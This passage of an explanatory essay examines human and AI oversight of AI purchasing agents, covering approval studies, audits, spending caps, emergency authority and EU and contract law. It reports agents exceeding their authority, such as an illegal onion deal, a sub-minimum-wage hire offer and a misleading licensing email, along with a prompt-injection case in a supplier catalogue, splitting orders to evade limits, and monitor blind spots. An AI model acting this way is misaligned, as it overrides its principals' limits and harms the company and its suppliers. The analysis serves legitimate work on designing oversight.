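| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The AI check in the second group flagged every action it should have, but people then approved almost half of them. Referring the right cases to a reviewer is therefore not enough to prevent bad decisions.

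The third group's figure partly reflects who was asked. Participants who chose "never" blocked those actions automatically, so only the more permissive participants answered requests. But that can't explain the whole difference, because the third group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, about 40% compared with 60% in the first group. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly just postponed the decision.

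The study used no real money. An unrequested action isn't always bad, and some people may have been glad of the insurance. In a company, though, a useful purchase that nobody authorised can slowly change what a system is allowed to do.

### A signature that shifts the blame

People can feel in control of a system without stopping much of what it does. Yan also asked participants how much control they felt they had, and the ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably, even though one group had let through far more than the others.

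Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the checking that oversight rules assign to them. He concludes that the rules give false reassurance and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty system because a person officially made the decision.

The same could happen at the invented company. If the system orders 5,000 defective fans and a buyer has signed the order, the directors can blame the buyer, even if they gave that buyer only one minute to read it. The company then has no reason to fix the system, and buyers will keep signing bad orders.

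Green wrote about governments, and people harmed by a government's decision often can't go elsewhere. A company that buys bad fans bears much of the loss itself, so it has more reason to find out what went wrong. A signature also has some value even when it prevents nothing, because an investigator then knows whom to ask. Still, Green's argument is a good reason to judge a review step by the bad decisions it stops rather than by whether someone signed the form.

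### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

One alternative is an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The manager told the shopkeeper to get its approval for all financial decisions and to price everything at a margin of at least 50%.

The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but it granted about eight times as many, an approval rate of nearly 90%. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the whole price. Someone who looked only at discounts would think the manager had solved the problem, even if the total given away had risen. For example, suppose a shop gives $100 a week in discounts, $30 in refunds and $30 in credits. The same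 changes would bring these to $20, $90 and $60, raising the weekly total from $160 to $170.

The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened despite the manager. It points out that the manager and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed the illegal onion contract, the manager called the idea brilliant.

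A shared model can't be the whole explanation, because the automated check in Claude Code is also a Claude model and it caught most of the dangerous commands. Its job is much narrower than the manager's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check performed worse. The manager discussed strategy with the shopkeeper all day and had its own sales targets. Coding and shopkeeping are different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that giving an AI reviewer a separate job matters more than giving it a senior role.

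When Anthropic tested the automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A purchasing check could similarly treat a director's remark that "we must not run out of fans" as approval for a two-year contract. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

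### Mistakes that people stopped

People caught some of the agents' worst ideas. An employee who knew that onion contracts were banned spoke up, and the AI manager cancelled the deal. When someone reported thefts from the shop's fridge, the AI shopkeeper began negotiating to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

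Neither of these colleagues seems to have been an assigned reviewer. They happened to see the conversation and knew something the agents had overlooked. A company can't rely on that kind of luck when a system places orders at night and nobody is reading its messages.

A planned review step stopped a different mistake at Andon Labs. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked a vending-machine agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposing a licensing deal and describing itself as part of a business that supplied algorithms. A person reviewed the email, and it never went out. The reviewer only had to know what a vending-machine business is for, and needed no special knowledge of algorithms. A required human step also stopped the $5 MacBook sale.

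These cases show that people can catch mistakes that an agent and its AI manager both miss, but not how often they do. Andon Labs and Anthropic could report only the errors that someone noticed, so nobody knows how many were missed. The staff also enjoyed trying to trick the agents, so they probably watched them more closely than a buyer would watch routine orders for screws.

### Automated monitors

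Andon Labs' staff could read almost every conversation with customers, but not everything the agents wrote to each other, reasoned about or did with their tools. The company therefore used AI models as monitors, in two stages.

The first stage runs alongside the agents and reports obvious problems in real time. Each monitor reads only a short window of messages to save money. The windows overlap so that a question and the reply right after it appear together in at least one window. In the second stage, Andon Labs periodically exports the full history and gives it to a reasoning model in much longer overlapping windows.

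The two stages detect different problems. Suppose the invented company's system orders 50 circuit boards every day for a month. Each order looks ordinary in a short window, but a model that reads the whole month's records could detect that the company has bought 1,500 boards and used only 600. That review happens later, when the system may already have installed some of the spare boards.

Monitors often can't verify what an agent writes. Reading a longer history helps if an earlier message contradicts a claim, but not if the history is consistently wrong. A human reviewer who sees only the same messages has the same problem.

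### When planners overrule the software

Retailers have long let people change automated orders, so researchers can compare the changes with what happened next. Özdemir and Tenhiälä, in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, examined orders for packaged meat and ready meals at a European supermarket chain. In one set of 3,901 proposed orders, planners reduced 842. The shelf ran empty after 154 of those reductions, or 18%. The other 82% reduced stock without emptying the shelf.

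That standard is generous, because a reduction counts as a success even if only one item was left. Some of the shelves might also have emptied without the planner's change. But reductions failed more often when the product had recently run out. Of the 128 reductions planners made within a week of the product running out, 51 (40%) led to another empty shelf, compared with 14% of the other 714.

Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to stockouts hiding demand. If a shop sells ten ready meals by noon and then runs out, the software may estimate that customers wanted 16. The planner sees ten sales, thinks the new order is too big and cuts it. Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimate that preventing planners from cutting orders just after a stockout would have gained the chain about four times as much profit as the extra stock would have cost.

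Planners can also overreact to the label "AI". *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. Planners corrected poor forecasts from an AI system more strongly than equally poor forecasts from a traditional model. So a company's programmers could approve almost anything an agent proposes while its planners overcorrect AI forecasts after one bad week.

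### When review has helped

The best evidence that a small change can improve review is a randomised trial reported in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026). The trial took place at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 vending machines, where software decides how much of each product to restock. The researchers divided 553 workers into three groups. One group could not change the software's orders, another could change them freely, and the third could reduce the order for at most two products per machine.

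Compared with allowing no changes, allowing unlimited changes cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. A limit of two changes cut stock by 1.28% without hurting sales. The limit worked because it made workers choose which products to change, and they chose better. Experienced workers gained the most from it. The trial measured real sales rather than opinions about oversight. But it tested only reductions in orders for cheap goods, so a factory would have to find its own limit.

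Reviewers also do better when they know something that the software doesn't. Kesavan and Kushwaha, in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), found that managers at a car-parts retailer reduced profits overall when they overruled its software. But the managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. Software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, and the managers may have known more about why customers were buying it. McKinley and colleagues similarly advise planners to step in when they know of an event that the system has missed, such as a strike at a supplier.

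Reviewers at the invented company would therefore be most useful if they had information of their own, few enough cases to examine properly, and permission to cause a delay. A buyer who has just heard that a copper supplier is about to close can improve the system's order, but the same buyer is unlikely to improve the hundredth order for screws that day and may make it worse.

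## Which decisions should need approval, and which only an audit?

The calculation of what a review gains also gives a rule for choosing which orders need approval. If the reviewer rarely stops good orders by mistake, the company should require approval when

(chance of a bad order) × (loss from a bad order) × (chance that the reviewer stops it) > cost of review and delay

Suppose 2% of the invented company's orders are bad, its reviewer stops 60% of those, and each review costs $50 in wages and waiting. If a bad order loses the company $10,000, a review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.6 = $120, so it is worth doing. If a bad order loses $1,000, a review prevents only $12, and the company should let the order through without review. The break-even loss is $50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $4,200. If the reviewer's catch rate were only 13.6%, like that of the testers of Claude Code,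 the break-even loss would be about $18,400.

The loss from a mistaken order can be very different from its price. If the company buys $30,000 of copper it doesn't need, it can resell the metal and might lose $1,500, so a review isn't worth $50. A $300 order for the wrong seals could stop a production line and lose $20,000, so a review is worth $240. Under a threshold based on price, the copper order would need review and the seal order wouldn't.

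Auditing an order afterward is sometimes better than requiring approval, even when approval would save more than it costs. Suppose a bad order loses $10,000, but the company can recover $8,000 by returning the goods within 30 days. An equally careful audit within that time saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $8,000 = $96 per order. If the audit costs only $20 because orders don't have to wait for it, the company gains $76 per order, compared with $70 from approval. If the goods can't be returned, the audit recovers nothing on that order and can only prevent the next bad one.

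### Fewer approvals in Punjab

The best field evidence for moving checks from before a purchase to after it comes from government offices. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) report a trial with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, that covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Monitors there approve the officers' spending. The trial gave some officers more autonomy by letting their monitors ask for only a short list of documents and letting the officers spend part of their budget as they saw fit.

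Autonomy cut the prices these officers paid by 9% without lowering quality. That saves $90 on a $1,000 purchase, more than the $50 assumed above for a review. But prices fell only where monitors caused delays. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the trial, puts the saving at about 15% in offices whose monitors tended to hold up approvals. A company whose approver answers within the hour is unlikely to save as much.

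The trial also kept some checks. Officers entered a detailed description of each item they bought, and auditors physically verified the entries. The goods were generic, so anyone could compare prices afterwards. Offices had paid between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25. A three-year copper contract would be much harder to judge this way. VoxDev recommends autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase, which suits pens and probably fans and screws.

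### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, so it can miss a rare loss that would ruin the company. Suppose one order in 100,000 would lose $4 million and bankrupt it. Reviewing an order prevents an average loss of only $24, so under the rule the order would go unreviewed. But a company that placed 10,000 such orders a year would have almost a 10% chance of bankruptcy every year. It would do best to identify the few kinds of order that could cause so much damage and review all of those. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes this approach. Its rule has an agent ask a person if the agent is too unsure of success, if the cost is above its spending limit, or if the action is irreversible, whatever the cost.

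Small orders can also add up to a lot of money. POGO's *Purchase Cards Cut Red Tape But Not Spending*, an article by a US watchdog group, reports that federal agencies spent $19 billion in 2015 on card purchases of less than $3,500 each, which means they made at least 5.4 million purchases. Agencies gave little attention to what they paid or received because each purchase seemed minor.

The rule also treats each order as a separate risk, but one AI system that buys for four plants and six warehouses can make the same mistake at all ten sites. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an invented example. A manufacturer's purchasing agent may spend up to 50,000 Indian rupees per order. One supplier's catalogue page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders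 at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

If a mistake would repeat on forty orders, catching it on the first saves forty times as much as catching a mistake that would happen only once. At the invented company, a review that prevents an average loss of $12 on a single order would then prevent a loss of $480. This is a good reason to review the first order of a new kind, even a cheap one, and let later ones through without review.

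Darapaneni and colleagues also write down a formula for the average cost of an order when errors spread:

T(a) = r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of orders that nobody reviews, r is the cost of a review, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed order. The number β sets how much worse that harm becomes as more orders go unreviewed. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake.

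If r = $50, h = $40 and β = 1.5, the simple rule would recommend no reviews because h is less than r. But each order would then cost $100 on average, compared with $50 if the company reviewed every order. The lowest average cost, just under $50, comes from leaving about 8% of orders unreviewed. If h is $15 instead, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78%, but this saves only about $1 per order compared with reviewing nothing. So the company needs to know whether its errors spread, but it doesn't need to calculate the share precisely. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that nobody has measured h or β in a working company.

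Finally, a company that applies the rule will normally count only its own losses. Suppose a bad order costs the company $1,000 and costs a small supplier $9,000 for parts it made and the company then refused. A review prevents an average loss of $120 across both firms, but the company counts only its own $12 and skips the review. Zhang warns that small suppliers may have to absorb such mistakes, or wait longer for payment during a dispute, because they lack the bargaining power to change the terms. The company could count its suppliers' losses too, but it has little financial reason to.

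Companies can handle many of these problems with operating limits, which are rules that people or ordinary software enforce from outside the AI system.

### Spending caps

A cap on each order limits the damage from one mistake, but limiting the damage from many also requires a cap on the running total. Financial regulators already require hard limits of this kind for automated trading. Long and colleagues tested a cap on total spending in the Beer Game, and it cut costs by 25% to 41% for three of the models. It also reduced the variation in Llama 4 Maverick's costs between runs from 46% of the average to 37%.

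Buyers often get around a cap on single orders. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let public bodies choose which companies could compete for contracts below a certain value. Contract values then clustered just under the limit, especially for construction and services. Auditors of the General Services Administration, a US federal agency, found that staff still split single purchases into several to stay below a limit, according to *Short Take*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Kelly.

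An AI agent could split orders to stay under an approval limit without intending to deceive anyone. If approval takes two days and the agent's target is on-time shipments, it can meet that target more easily with two $4,000 orders than with one $8,000 order. Staying under a limit isn't always harmful, though. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that Italian administrations that kept public works contracts below such limits attracted fewer bidders, but the effects on price were mixed and some other results improved.

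Running totals prevent an agent from avoiding a limit by splitting orders, if they cover all sites and group orders by item and by supplier. In the example of the hidden instructions, a limit of 300,000 rupees a month for each supplier would have stopped the agent after six full-sized orders. An auditor can also compare the number of orders just below and just above the limit. If the limit is $5,000, sixty orders between $4,500 and $5,000 but only five between $5,000 and $5,500 would be a reason to look more closely.

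But a limit on the running total can block purchases that the company needs when demand really rises, and it doesn't control what the money buys. An agent with $20,000 a month for electronics could spend it on circuit boards for customers or on servers for itself.

### Supplier lists and a set of written rules

A list of permitted suppliers stops an agent from buying from a company that nobody has checked. It doesn't stop a permitted supplier from overcharging, which may be what happened in the example of the hidden instructions. The list should also name the goods each supplier may sell, because a firm approved for fans might also sell servers. Someone other than the agent has to maintain the list, or the agent can add any supplier.

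In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) combine such a list with other rules for agents that run a supermarket chain's supply chain. A person must approve every order above $10,000. The agents may contact only verified suppliers. During a disruption, a person must review every change of supplier, whatever its value. Another rule requires a person to confirm any irreversible action and gives purchase orders as an example. Read literally, this rule covers every order, so the $10,000 threshold would have no effect.

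Nobody has yet shown that this rule set works in practice. Bandara and colleagues ran four scenarios ten times each, varying the wording each time, and the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. These runs tested whether agents follow the rules, but not whether the rules prevent losses in a working supermarket. In the scenario involving a $45,000 order, the agent asked for approval in nine of the ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 55%.

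The agent had the rules in its instructions and decided for itself whether they applied. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent that understands the reason for a rule can apply it to cases its author didn't foresee. This could help when an agent has to judge whether two suppliers' warranties are equivalent. But checking whether $45,000 is more than $10,000 takes no judgement, and a line of ordinary software would get it right every time. Bandara and colleagues also recommend adding such software where a company needs certainty.

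### Separation of duties

At the invented company, the AI system could place orders while purchasing staff control the supplier list, warehouse staff count the goods, and finance pays only if the order, the count and the invoice agree. With this separation of duties, a false delivery requires at least two people or systems to make the same mistake or work together.

Approval rules also need to cover what happens when an approver doesn't answer. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents in companies, separates an agent's ability to start an action from the authority to carry it out. If no answer arrives in time, the software holds or ends the action, so the agent can't get approval by sending requests when the approver is asleep.

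Separating duties doesn't make an order sensible. Warehouse staff would correctly sign for the Stockholm café's 6,000 napkins, and finance would correctly pay for them. Separating them also gives little protection if one AI model does several of the jobs, since the same misunderstanding could affect all of them.

### Approval for irreversible steps

An order is reversible as long as the company can undo it at a reasonable cost. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists all purchases among the actions that need confirmation, but a buyer can often cancel an order for fans until the supplier ships them. The company can make more orders reversible by holding them for a few hours before sending them. A reviewer can cancel bad orders during that time, and the rest go out without needing approval.

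Long contracts and plant closures should need approval because they are expensive to undo. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe a purchasing agent that is offered an exclusive multi-year contract. Software outside the agent pauses the deal and sends it to the purchasing director, with the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier and the market, and the rules that triggered the review. The director can approve, reject or change the deal. Routine reorders continue without anyone's approval.

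This works only if the director has time to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum number of reviews per person. When requests exceed that limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers spend less time on each request.

A series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result. If the system moves a few more fan orders to a new supplier every week, the company can cancel any one of them. But after six months, the old supplier may have closed its production line, leaving the company unable to switch back. Approving orders one at a time would not reveal this shift early, but a running total for each supplier would.

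### Random sampling

An auditor can check a random sample of the orders that go through without approval. The agent can't know which orders the auditor will choose, so it can't prepare only those for inspection. Suppose the invented company places 2,000 small orders a month and an auditor examines 100 of them. At $50 per review, the audit costs $5,000 a month, while reviewing every order would cost $100,000.

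If 40 of the 2,000 orders contain the same mistake, and an auditor who samples 100 orders recognises it 60% of the time, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. If only one order contains the mistake, the chance is 3%. Because sampling will usually miss an isolated error, the company should approve orders in advance if even one mistake would be serious.

A small sample can reveal a lot when problems are common. According to Jackson Kelly, the auditors of the General Services Administration drew 35 card purchases at random and found that 23 lacked the required documents. Staff later produced the papers for six, leaving 17 without. From this sample, the auditors could estimate that between about a third and two thirds of all the purchases had the same problem. A missing document doesn't mean the purchase was bad, but an auditor may be unable to tell without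 it.

The auditor should also spread the checks over the month. If the forty overpriced orders went out two per working day, a check at the end of the month could catch the problem only after all forty had gone out, while daily checks could catch it after the first two. The total work is the same, since five checks a day over 20 working days add up to 100.

### Widening authority in stages

The company can start with a small permission and widen it as evidence accumulates. The system might first order screws for one plant, then fans for all four, and only later choose between permitted suppliers. *Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience* (Pogna, 2026), a master's thesis based on interviews and focus groups, proposes lists of actions that are always or never allowed. Pogna argues that a system's autonomy should never exceed the organisation's proven ability to monitor it and undo what it does.

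The company must check many orders to show that serious errors are rare. If it checks 300 orders and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 orders with no serious error. These figures assume that the checks find every serious error and that future orders resemble past ones. A good record with screws is therefore weak evidence about contracts, and the company should return the system to an earlier stage when it adopts a new version of the AI model.

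An AI system's authority should also be reducible. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe an agent whose deals with new suppliers have unusually narrow margins and whose messages repeatedly come close to revealing confidential information. No single deal breaks a rule, but over three months the pattern is worrying. Supervisory software then lowers the agent's spending limit or requires a person to review new suppliers. Their prototype doesn't show how often such a response would be justified.

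### Stopping the system and buying by hand

If something goes wrong, the company can cancel the system's right to place orders. But the plants still need copper and fans the next morning, and a company that can't buy them without the system will hesitate to stop it.

The company should therefore practise handing control from the agent to staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long people take to acknowledge an alert and to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime. In the invented company, staff have competent control once they know which orders are open and can reach and pay the suppliers.

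Suppose a drill shows that staff need nine days to take over buying fans from the AI system, while the plants hold enough fans for six. Stopping the system would then halt production for three days. The company could hold three more days of stock or keep an up-to-date list of open orders outside the system. It could also have staff buy fans by hand for one week every few months, so that they remember how.

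Stopping the system doesn't cancel contracts that suppliers have already accepted. Staff who know about a drill in advance will also probably respond faster than they would to a real incident at two in the morning.

### Six decisions at the plants

The table applies these methods to the invented company.

| Decision | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | No approval if the supplier is on the list and the order is within the caps | Random sample every week |
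| New supplier | Purchasing staff approve the supplier and a small first order | Inspection of the first deliveries |
| Long exclusive contract | The directors approve the terms | Yearly comparison with market prices |
| Change to the network, such as moving work between plants | The directors approve, after a trial at one site if possible | Comparison of deliveries and stock with the plan |
| Own use | Finance sets a monthly allowance and approves anything above it | Count of servers and a material balance |
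| Unexplained recipient | Staff hold the shipment until they confirm who the recipient is | Search for earlier shipments to the same address |

The simple rule would never flag purchases the system makes for its own use, because they don't appear as losses in the accounts. If the system buys itself a server for $3,000, the company owns a server worth $3,000. The concern is how the system's needs grow, so the company sets a monthly allowance instead of judging each purchase. Finance sets the allowance because a plant manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to give the system more computing power.

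Holding a shipment to an unexplained recipient does little harm if the recipient is a real customer, since a phone call may settle the matter within an hour. If there is no customer, the units may be much harder to find once they have left. The company would probably find it harder to set a rule for network changes, because small ones happen all the time. It needs a threshold, such as allowing up to 5% of a plant's work to be moved for a week without approval.

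### When a supplier fails overnight

The strongest practical objection to prior approval is that it delays orders when speed matters most. Suppose a fire closes the invented company's main fan supplier, and one plant will lose $80,000 for every day it stands idle. The system finds a substitute supplier. Say there is a 10% chance that the order is bad, which would cost $60,000, and a reviewer would stop 60% of bad orders. Approval would then prevent an average loss of $3,600. The idle plant loses that much in about 65 minutes, so approval saves money only if the reviewer answers within about an hour.

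Yet the system may be least reliable in a disruption, because it has little experience of similar events. Bandara and colleagues also want a person to review every change of supplier during a disruption, though their reason is that the disruption makes the supply chain itself riskier. Their rule makes sense if the reviewer is on duty, but on a public holiday it could leave a plant idle for days.

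The company can avoid much of this conflict by deciding in advance what the system may buy in an emergency. Purchasing staff would choose substitute suppliers while there is time to compare warranties, and set a maximum price and quantity. In an emergency, the system could order up to two weeks' supply of fans from those suppliers at no more than 30% above the usual price. This authority would not cover extra servers for the system itself, and it would expire after 72 hours. An auditor would examine every order within a week.

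For anything outside these limits, the company can set a deadline for the reviewer to answer. Luo and Leon-Garcia give the example of a chemical accident in which agents recommend evacuating several city blocks. The incident commander receives their reasons and a limited time to respond, then approves the evacuation and adds another block. Sending out standard equipment requires no approval. For the fans, the company could let the system buy two days' supply if nobody answers within an hour, and hold the rest of the order.

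Public purchasing already has exceptions like this. ProcurementExpress' *2 CFR 200 § 200.320*, a software vendor's page about a US rule for federal grants, describes when recipients may buy without competition, including in a public emergency. It also lists 5,563 audit findings under the rule, which shows that auditors check purchases afterwards. Most of those findings may concern ordinary purchases, so the number doesn't show how often recipients misuse the exception.

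A person should declare the emergency, because a system that could declare it could widen its own authority whenever approval was inconvenient. The auditor should then check what caused the shortage as well as what the system bought. If running low on fans gives the system more freedom to choose suppliers, it has less reason to keep enough fans in stock.

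## Who should do the reviewing, and what does the law require?

A reviewer of the invented company's system needs to be independent of the plants, have access to the records and the stock, recognise a bad decision, and act before the damage spreads, but no candidate meets all four requirements.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed | Harm it has a reason to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
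| Internal audit | Shares an employer with the plants | Nearly everything, on any day | Knows the business, perhaps not AI | Hours or days | Waste and fraud that cost the company money |
| Independent auditor | Separate firm, but the company usually pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Good at records and stock counts | Weeks or months | False accounts that could damage its reputation |
| Suppliers and banks | Separate firms with their own interests | Only their own dealings with the company | Suppliers know the goods, banks know payment fraud | Minutes or days | Unpaid bills, fraud and bad loans |
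| Public regulator | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Records that the law lets it demand | Varies a lot | Often months | Harm to workers, customers and the public |

Internal audit, the department that checks a company's records and controls, is a sensible choice to review everyday orders. But the directors set its budget, and they may not welcome bad news about the system's own use.

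Suppliers and banks already check some orders. A supplier may phone about an order ten times the usual size, but it earns money when a customer buys too much. A bank can see that the company paid an electronics firm $30,000, but not whether the money bought circuit boards or servers. Suppliers and banks are therefore more useful for confirming the company's records than for judging its decisions.

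An outside auditor's honesty depends partly on who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The invented company's directors could copy part of this by choosing the auditor themselves, rather than letting the plants choose, and having another firm recount one warehouse.

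### Harm that costs the company nothing

A company that counts only its own losses may approve a profitable sale that harms someone else. For example, if the system shipped 300 cooling units to a trading firm that paid in full and passed them on to a weapons plant, the company's accounts would show only a successful sale.

A fine can turn that harm into a cost for the company. If the shipment does $200,000 of harm and the authorities detect one such shipment in ten, a $2 million fine makes the average penalty equal to the harm. But a company with only $500,000 can't pay more than that, so its average penalty is at most $50,000.

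The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules set in advance work better when a firm couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability afterwards works better when the firm understands the risk better than a regulator does. By this reasoning, regulators can mostly leave companies to review their own fan orders. Public rules are better suited to diverted goods, since the victims may never learn who supplied them.

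### When a supply system is high-risk under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, meaning essential digital services, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act includes them because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life (*Recital 55*).

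The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance optimisation or automation. A system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts even if its owner calls it an optimisation tool.

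*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the test for this class "a narrow gateway". Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow it is. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while one that predicts the load on a network is not. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because the link to the harm isn't direct, although it accepts that wrong forecasts could affect the grid's stability.

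A harder case would be a water company whose purchasing agent lets the chlorine run out. The amended text could cover this agent, because its failure might endanger health. The Commission's reasoning about direct links suggests it would not be covered, since staff or an alarm would normally notice the empty tank before anyone drank untreated water. Courts have not had to decide, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

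The Act almost certainly won't require the invented company to keep its purchasing agent's logs, manage the agent's risks or assign anyone to oversee it, because the company sells cooling units to data centres but doesn't run their safety systems. The company still has a lighter duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, though under the amendment it need not guarantee any particular level. Since August 2026, developers have also had to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This would apply to an agent that writes to a supplier's sales staff.

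The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Factory machinery now follows a separate route, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

A system already in use before the deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could install an agent in November 2027 to avoid the duties, but it might lose the exemption if it later replaced the underlying AI model.

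### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 is the part of the Act most closely related to external review. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. Oversight measures must match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy.

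The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It requires confirmation from two people only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, with some exceptions. For a lower-risk infrastructure system, a person who watches a log and can press a stop button might be enough, even though that person is only an observer, the role people have at the highest of the five autonomy levels. The article also doesn't require the overseer to come from outside the company, so the overseer could be a plant employee whose bonus depends on output.

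The AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring the developer to help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Being aware of the bias won't by itself help a buyer who has only one minute to review each order.

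### Whom an automated order binds

If the invented company's agent orders 5,000 fans by mistake, the company usually can't escape the contract by saying that nobody approved the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by software, if the law attributes the software's action to the person the contract would bind.

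The official comments on the 1999 act treat such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They also describe future programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. The parties can agree on who an automated order is attributed to. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who uses the system to place orders. A supplier can't rely on an order if the supplier knew or should have known that the buyer could not reasonably have expected it. The model law is binding only in countries that have enacted it.

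In Zhang's example of the commodity bought during a price spike, the buyer would probably have to pay, because the purchase was within the agent's programmed tolerance and a supplier has no obvious reason to think a 12% higher price is a mistake. The users who posed as an employee to get MacBooks for $5 would have had a much weaker claim, because they deceived the agent.

Courts may struggle with the cases in between. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Since a program has no knowledge, the court asked what the programmer knew, and it upheld the trades because he had not knowingly exploited a mistake. That test is harder to apply to a purchasing agent built on a general AI model than to a program with fixed rules, because the model's developer has never heard of the supplier or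 the fans.

Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by telling suppliers about the agent's limits. If the supply contract says that orders above $10,000 need a named buyer's confirmation, a larger order without that confirmation shouldn't bind the company. A cap that only the company knows about gives much less protection.

### Who bears the loss

The company that pays for the unwanted fans may try to recover the money from the firm that sold it the agent. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, an article by the US law firm Foley, warns that standard contracts often limit such claims to the fees paid. If the agent costs $60,000 a year and a bad order costs $900,000, the company might recover only $60,000. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as stopped production, which are among the losses a purchasing agent is most likely to cause.

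The company would also have to show what went wrong. An agent that orders too much may have had a faulty model, duplicated sales data, bad settings or too little supervision, and a different firm may be responsible for each. Foley recommends contracts that set the agent's limits, give the buyer the agent's decision logs and raise the seller's liability. A small manufacturer may lack the bargaining power to get those terms. Foley sells advice on such contracts, but its description of the gap is plausible.

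New EU product liability rules will not help much, because they do not cover a factory's surplus stock or lost profit. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the rules treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for injuries and some damage to private property.

### Where inputs come from and where products go

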